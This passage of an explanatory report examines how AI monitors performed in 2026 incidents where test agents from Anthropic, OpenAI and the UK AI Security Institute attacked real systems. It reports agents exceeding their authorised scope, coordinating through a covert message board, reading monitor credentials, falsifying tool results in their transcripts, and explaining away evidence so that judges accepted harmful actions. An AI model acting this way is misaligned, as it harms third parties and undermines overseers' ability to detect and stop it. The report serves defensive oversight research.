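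The offline monitor reviews records after the fact. In the version Anthropic tested, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript and a second stage filters out false alarms. It would have comfortably caught the Opus 4.7 incident. In the Mythos 5 run, it flagged about 1% of actions, or roughly 19 of 1,881. That might have been enough to catch the incident if every flag went straight to a person, but Anthropic thinks its monitoring would probably have missed it.

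### Why the agent's reasoning misled the monitor

Mythos 5 initially wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack on real people's systems and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet must be simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. From then on, it explained away almost everything that suggested otherwise. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

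Anthropic found that Mythos 5, in its reasoning, described 72% of the outputs it received as part of the simulation and clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but the context of the run had changed how it interpreted it.

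The offline monitor received Mythos 5's explanations along with the evidence. Publishing a malicious package is acceptable in a sealed simulation but a serious attack outside one, so the monitor could identify the action correctly and still accept the agent's explanation of where it was running. Most of auto mode's known misses are similar in that the classifier recognised the danger but was wrong about what the user had permitted.

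The exercise's instructions made the excuse more believable. They falsely stated that the agent had no internet access, so a judge that trusted them had good reason to think any website in the transcript was fake. In *ScopeJudge*, judges needed the user's instructions to recognise violations. Here the instructions didn't define a scope, and their false statement could make a judge less accurate.

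Removing the agent's reasoning raised the monitor's flag rate on Mythos 5 from about 1% to about 50%. The auto mode result is consistent with this, since auto mode never receives the agent's explanations and denied 66% of the actions in that run. Some of the gap between the two monitors' results must come from their different instructions and purposes.

The models' reasoning misled people as well. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). It based this judgement largely on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew the judgement and acknowledged that a model's account of its own beliefs had been too weak a basis for it. Human reviewers who read a long, apparently sincere explanation may need the same protection as a judge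 model.

But a monitor that never saw the reasoning would have missed the incident involving the internal research model. The offline monitor flagged none of that run's tool calls or their results. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that the agent had harmed anyone. The monitor raised an alarm only because the agent eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. That was probably luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the agent recognised a real company, the agent backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

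A monitor could judge each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, with an investigation if either judgment raises an alarm. By Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents. It would also cost about twice as much and produce the false alarms of both versions, which matters when only one run in thousands contains a break-in.

A team could also copy Anthropic's experiment by showing individual outputs to a fresh model and asking only whether they come from a real system. The 79% result is encouraging, but it comes from a run that spent nearly all its time on the real internet. The team would first need to know how often the fresh model mistakes a good simulation for a real system.

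Evidence from outside the transcript would be better than either. If a test is supposed to have no internet connection, a network log that shows one proves it exists, whatever the agent has written. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the problem sooner by checking the connections before the tests or reviewing the network logs more thoroughly.

### Getting an agent to stop

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with small changes to see what would make the agents stop. Anthropic ran these experiments to explain the models' behaviour, but the results also suggest what a monitor should tell an agent when it intervenes.

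In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and never when there was no reminder. A scope statement at the start of a run with 1,881 actions may therefore have little effect by the end. A gate can repeat the relevant limit just before the agent would cross it.

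The content of the message also matters. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company it was attacking as real, so further proof made no difference.

| What Anthropic added to the Opus 4.7 run | Replays in which it still accessed the real company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A domain record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

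After the notice on the site, nearly all the agent's remaining access was read-only. A refusal that said "you don't have permission" would have been much more useful for this agent than one that said "this is a real company". Mythos 5 had concluded that nothing was real, so a message saying the target was real would have been more useful for it. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message explicitly stated that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the replays.

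A useful refusal would therefore cover both points, but the fixed text in most Claude Code sessions doesn't. According to Anthropic, none of the agents in these incidents tried to conceal what they were doing. For agents like them, giving a specific reason for the refusal may be worth the risk that a less honest agent would use it to reword its request.

Questioning the agent before it continues is less reliable. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the permission did not cover one.

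Mythos 5 was much harder to persuade to stop. In some replays it admitted a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of those cases, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. It was also twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that the operators would not read the answer (27% against 13%). A monitor could use such questions to collect evidence, but it shouldn't lift a block because of the agent's answers.

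### Monitors that end the run

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had monitored only some high-risk evaluations live. For the rest, it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now added a classifier that looks for an agent aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier detects one of these, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

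Ending the task is a stronger response than auto mode's. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 tried variations on a blocked action, which it could not have done if the first block had ended its run. A false alarm might waste a day of an agent's work on a practice exercise, but the developer can repeat the exercise. A security team would have to think harder before letting a monitor stop an agent that was containing an intruder.

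The new classifier also has an easier task than the judges in *ScopeJudge*. In a test that should be sealed, any contact with the internet is a problem, so the classifier doesn't have to work out who owns a server or what a client meant, which a monitor of real penetration tests still has to do.

In September, Anthropic reported that the new monitors "reliably" catch the behaviour in the incidents, but it gave no detection rate for them, although it did for the other monitors. Anthropic built the new monitors in response to these incidents, so it would be surprising if they missed that behaviour. It would be more informative to test them on other kinds of escape and to count how many ordinary exercises they interrupt.

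Anthropic uses a similar classifier in some of its training environments, where an agent improves by repeating tasks and receiving rewards. A model that loses rewards whenever the classifier catches it might learn to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the classifier to avoid encouraging this.

Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards now also have to commit to certain practices. Before each evaluation, they should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Throughout the run, a monitor should check the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity against a written scope. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

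The practices also call for writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that has been told it has no access, but finds a working connection, can conclude that the internet must be fake. A rule against access applies whether the internet is real or simulated, and a judge model can enforce it without deciding which it is.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the faults lasted longer. It suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents, because a model that can earn rewards by cheating may learn to pursue a task by harmful means. The reviewers had more flagged environments than they could fix or filter out, so this may be another case where too many alerts made people worse at responding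 to them.

Newer models cause less harm but still need monitors. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. In this experiment, the two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

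### How much activity the monitors cover

A monitor can catch only what it reads. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes what the offline monitors cover.

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from commonly used agent software | The model's output | All |
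| Other reasoning that involves tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Important tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other activity that involves tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The only monitor with full coverage reads what the model writes but not the material the model is responding to, such as tool results. An explanation like Mythos 5's could mislead this monitor especially easily, because it can't check the explanation against those results.

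The blog places the incidents in the category with 0.2% coverage, which is the blogger's own interpretation. If it is right, the effect of that coverage depends on how the monitor samples. If it sampled whole runs, it would have had a 1 in 500 chance of reading the Mythos 5 run at all. If it sampled individual actions, it would have read about four of the run's 1,881. The chance of at least one flag would then have been about 4% with a 1% flag rate, or about 85% with the 50% rate that Anthropic measured after removing the reasoning.

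Thin sampling can therefore work on an agent that misbehaves for hours, provided the judge recognises the misbehaviour. It is nearly useless against a single destructive command. In an example from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs.

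Neither logging nor offline monitoring covered that employee's agents, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

These coverage figures are already out of date. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covers events up to 15 July, before Anthropic had found the incidents. By September, Anthropic said its offline monitoring covered nearly all internal use of agents. It was running an additional classifier designed for incidents like these.

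Wider coverage will produce more flags, and people can read only some of them. As of the August report, the filters passed about 50 trajectories a week to researchers for manual review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a person. It recommends that companies report the second figure too, which is sensible because discarding an attack's flag has the same effect as missing the attack.

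### What outsiders have been able to check

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has been unusually open about them but has an interest in showing that its newer monitors work. It replayed the monitors on only three incidents, all from one partner's test environment. It didn't report how often auto mode or the offline monitor would flag a capture-the-flag run in which nothing went wrong, so their precision in such tests is unknown. Anthropic has published the redacted Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can try their own judge models on the hardest of the three cases.

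METR agreed in September to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

It has published other reviews of Anthropic in the meantime, which show how much such work depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

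METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns a different subject. Anthropic redacted from that report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that might help competitors. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. That should allow METR to test the monitors directly. A METR staff member had already spent three weeks in February and March attacking the offline monitoring, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

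In a March review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also suspected there might be other worrying behaviour not yet detected. By then, the record of an early version of Opus 4.6 breaking into a stranger's computer had been in Anthropic's files for about two months.

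## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what the alarms showed and who acted

Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records. OpenAI's security systems raised several alarms and its staff investigated them, but its agents still broke into another company.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must attack a practice program through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes how the agents used the store to leave each other messages, reached the internet through it on 8 July, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for ways to cheat on the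 test.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate review of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

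### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used a message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Not reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
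| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed a crash of the package store | Incident responders | Took the store offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual calls involving access rights | Incident responders | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The dates in OpenAI's report support this, since the May observation came more than six weeks before the break-in and the June alert two weeks before it. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But "failed to act" is too harsh a description of 5 July, when OpenAI shut down the store, revoked the agents' credentials and then told the store's developer about the flaw. The early warnings also concerned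 other runs, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face started on 7 July or later.

The June alert was the best missed chance to intervene. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before. The responders correctly concluded that an evaluation was using the store as a message board and as a route through the network, but they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps scanning a network looked normal for an agent in a hacking exercise. Responders didn't find the unauthorised administrator account until nine days later.

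According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, because what the June responders had learned about it had not reached them. The July repairs closed the flaw the agents had used, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations without addressing the agents' habit of cooperating through shared systems. Agents had a new board by the afternoon of 8 July.

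Six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, an alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems finally led responders to stop the runs. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these, but a monitor is less dependable if the agents it watches can obtain its credentials.

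At that point OpenAI still hadn't connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. It had contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them in response to the attack.

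### Which part of the monitoring failed

The evidence is clearest for an alert that people read but didn't act on. The responders on 27 June had identified the right evaluation and much of the right explanation. Stopping it then would have interrupted the agents while they were still inside OpenAI's network. That might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI could have restarted the evaluation, as it did after 5 July.

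The runs also had no suitable monitor. The security tool watched the network and computer accounts, but OpenAI had left its production classifiers and Auto-review off, and had mostly used chain-of-thought monitoring on coding agents rather than on research evaluations.

Many of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that they were out of scope and carried on, so a judge model that read this reasoning would have had plenty of evidence. One agent wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Anthropic's Mythos 5, by contrast, believed it was in a simulation, and that belief misled the monitor.

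The monitoring that was running probably missed important behaviour too. OpenAI mentions no alerts between 5 and 19 July, although agents got around its outbound network controls and ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers in that time. It's unclear whether the security tool detected nothing or produced alerts that OpenAI left out of its account.

A simple count of what agents were writing to the package store might have been enough to alert someone, without any judge model. Agents were supposed to use the store to install software, but by 20 July the part with the message board held about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues identified about 1.2 million of these as messages or pieces of files, and estimated from a sample that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. An unusual volume of entries doesn't prove an attack, but it would have been a reason to look.

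Every alert in OpenAI's report reached a responder, so there is no evidence that one went unread there. The intrusion at Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests a warning may have waited for a responder, but Hugging Face hasn't published the time of its first alert.

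Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the agents considered telling OpenAI about the coordination, and none did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, but its refusal alerted no one. A monitoring plan that relied on agents to ask for help would have received no requests.

As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI's alarms didn't end the attack on Hugging Face either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

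### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a more successful use of models. Its detection system uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in security data. The system flagged the attack by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone. Model-based triage therefore caught a real intrusion, though Hugging Face gives no false-alarm rate. The agents had also been taking data from its servers since early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face did not cut them off until Monday.

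To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face then used analysis agents to build a timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, list the stolen credentials and distinguish real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's later investigation supports part of the result, because both companies found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account, which the agents had used to store files.

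Fortune (2026) gives the final count as 17,600 actions and reports that most of them failed. Every destructive call the agents made to a cloud service ran in a mode that only simulates the action. A reviewer who sampled a few events could easily have seen only failed attempts and harmless tests. The danger came from the few successes that built on each other, so the reviewer would have needed to see the events in order.

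### When the model refuses to look

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or say how many requests were blocked. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 had the best F1 in *ScopeJudge*, so it was not necessarily a weaker judge for this work.

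Wijk and colleagues had the same problem inside OpenAI. Classifiers meant to prevent cyberattacks interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers, which they describe as crucial.

A monitor of penetration testing agents has to read attack commands, so a blocked request could leave it unable to judge a command when its verdict matters most. A security team should test its monitor on old attack logs before a job and keep a second model ready, as Hugging Face recommends. During the job, the software should treat a refusal like any other missing verdict and hold the action, since the monitor is probably most likely to refuse when a command is obviously dangerous.

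### What METR's review could and couldn't establish

The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for anyone to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. This used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

The analysis was often unreliable. An analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and the reviewers took some time to notice. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked another analysis agent to check, it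 suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model lied to protect the agents, but they couldn't rule it out. They got somewhat better results by changing their prompts. A second analyst model from another developer would have reduced the risk of shared sympathies, though it might have made some of the same mistakes.

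Some agents also worked out how to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 of the transcripts contained false tool results of this kind. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of this technique, and the preparations were still visible in the record. But their classifier missed at least one known case, so it may have missed others.

OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none of them affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave the reviewers, unless its monitors use a different record or OpenAI was describing a narrower kind of manipulation. If an agent can falsify part of the record of its actions, the operator needs network logs stored where the agent can't reach them.

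The review can't confirm OpenAI's account of the alarms. The agreement between the parties excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs from the review, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, after OpenAI had dealt with the first three warnings. The evidence for the dates and for OpenAI's decisions therefore comes mainly from the company's own report, although some of these details are believable because they reflect badly on OpenAI.

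### The UK AI Security Institute's response

A few days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do under realistic conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

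The tests began on 25 July. On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers leaving AISI's systems. According to OpenAI (2026), which AISI had informed of the case, staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. Cyber Daily reports only that AISI launched its investigation within an hour. In both accounts, people acted quickly once they had the alert.

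| | Time from first known unauthorised activity to the alert | Time from the alert to stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June alert | At least a month | Responders let the run continue |
| OpenAI, 19 July alert | 11 days after agents regained internet access | 5.5 hours until shutdown began |
| AISI, 28 July alert | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour |

AISI responded to the incident better than it detected it, since the agents may have been acting outside their scope for up to three days. A monitor of data transfers can spot large movements of data, but it could easily miss an agent that registers an account with an outside service, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known real-world harm, so the delay seems to have done little damage this time.

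Stopping was probably also easier for AISI, which had 122 runs to deal with, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's staff had also just seen from news of the Hugging Face attack what an unexplained alert might mean. Still, they stopped the agents without first establishing exactly what the agents were doing. OpenAI's responders had a fuller explanation on 27 June but let their agents continue.

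AISI's case might not have been easy for a judge model to decide. The prompt listed the practice networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the open internet. Attacking a stranger is plainly out of scope, but it is less clear whether creating an account with an outside service is too, and the judge would have needed a written rule to treat that consistently.

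### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring, which the July runs lacked, to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security.

OpenAI wants its system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

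The requirement to pause may matter more than the new monitors because it changes what happens when people are unsure. The evaluation should now stop unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong, whereas in June it continued unless somebody decided to stop it. If responders had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

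A loose definition of a false alarm could undo this benefit. The June alert correctly reported that an agent had scanned the network, but a responder might still dismiss such a scan as normal behaviour for a hacking test. OpenAI is therefore drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify which teams must take part and who can decide to pause or restart an evaluation. That should make it more likely that responders' leaders hear about a discovery like the message board.

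OpenAI was still developing some of these measures when it published its report, including a tool to stop all runs of a particular evaluation at once and another to end a run if nobody answered a page. The need for the first tool was clear in July. Responders began stopping ExploitGym on the 19th, but OpenAI didn't report until the 23rd that the research model's whole family had been shut down, and it found another version still running on the 29th. According to SANS, a security training organisation, practitioners who wrote a separate post-mortem on the attack also recommend naming human owners for agents and agreeing in advance who has the authority to shut them down.

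OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. Both results are encouraging because the agents took many steps over several days, so a monitor could miss some of them and still raise the alarm in time.

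But OpenAI designed the expanded monitoring after studying this attack, and it acknowledges that hindsight made such behaviour easier to find. It does not report how many runs it tested with Auto-review, or the false-alarm rate of either monitor. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, it would produce 200 false alerts. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 100 hours, unless responders could group alerts from the same evaluation.

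The report describes no new incident in which the revised system caught an agent and a person stopped it. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Unannounced drills could also test the people who respond to alerts, if OpenAI measured how long they took to pause a run and whether they paused it when the alert looked like ordinary hacking practice.
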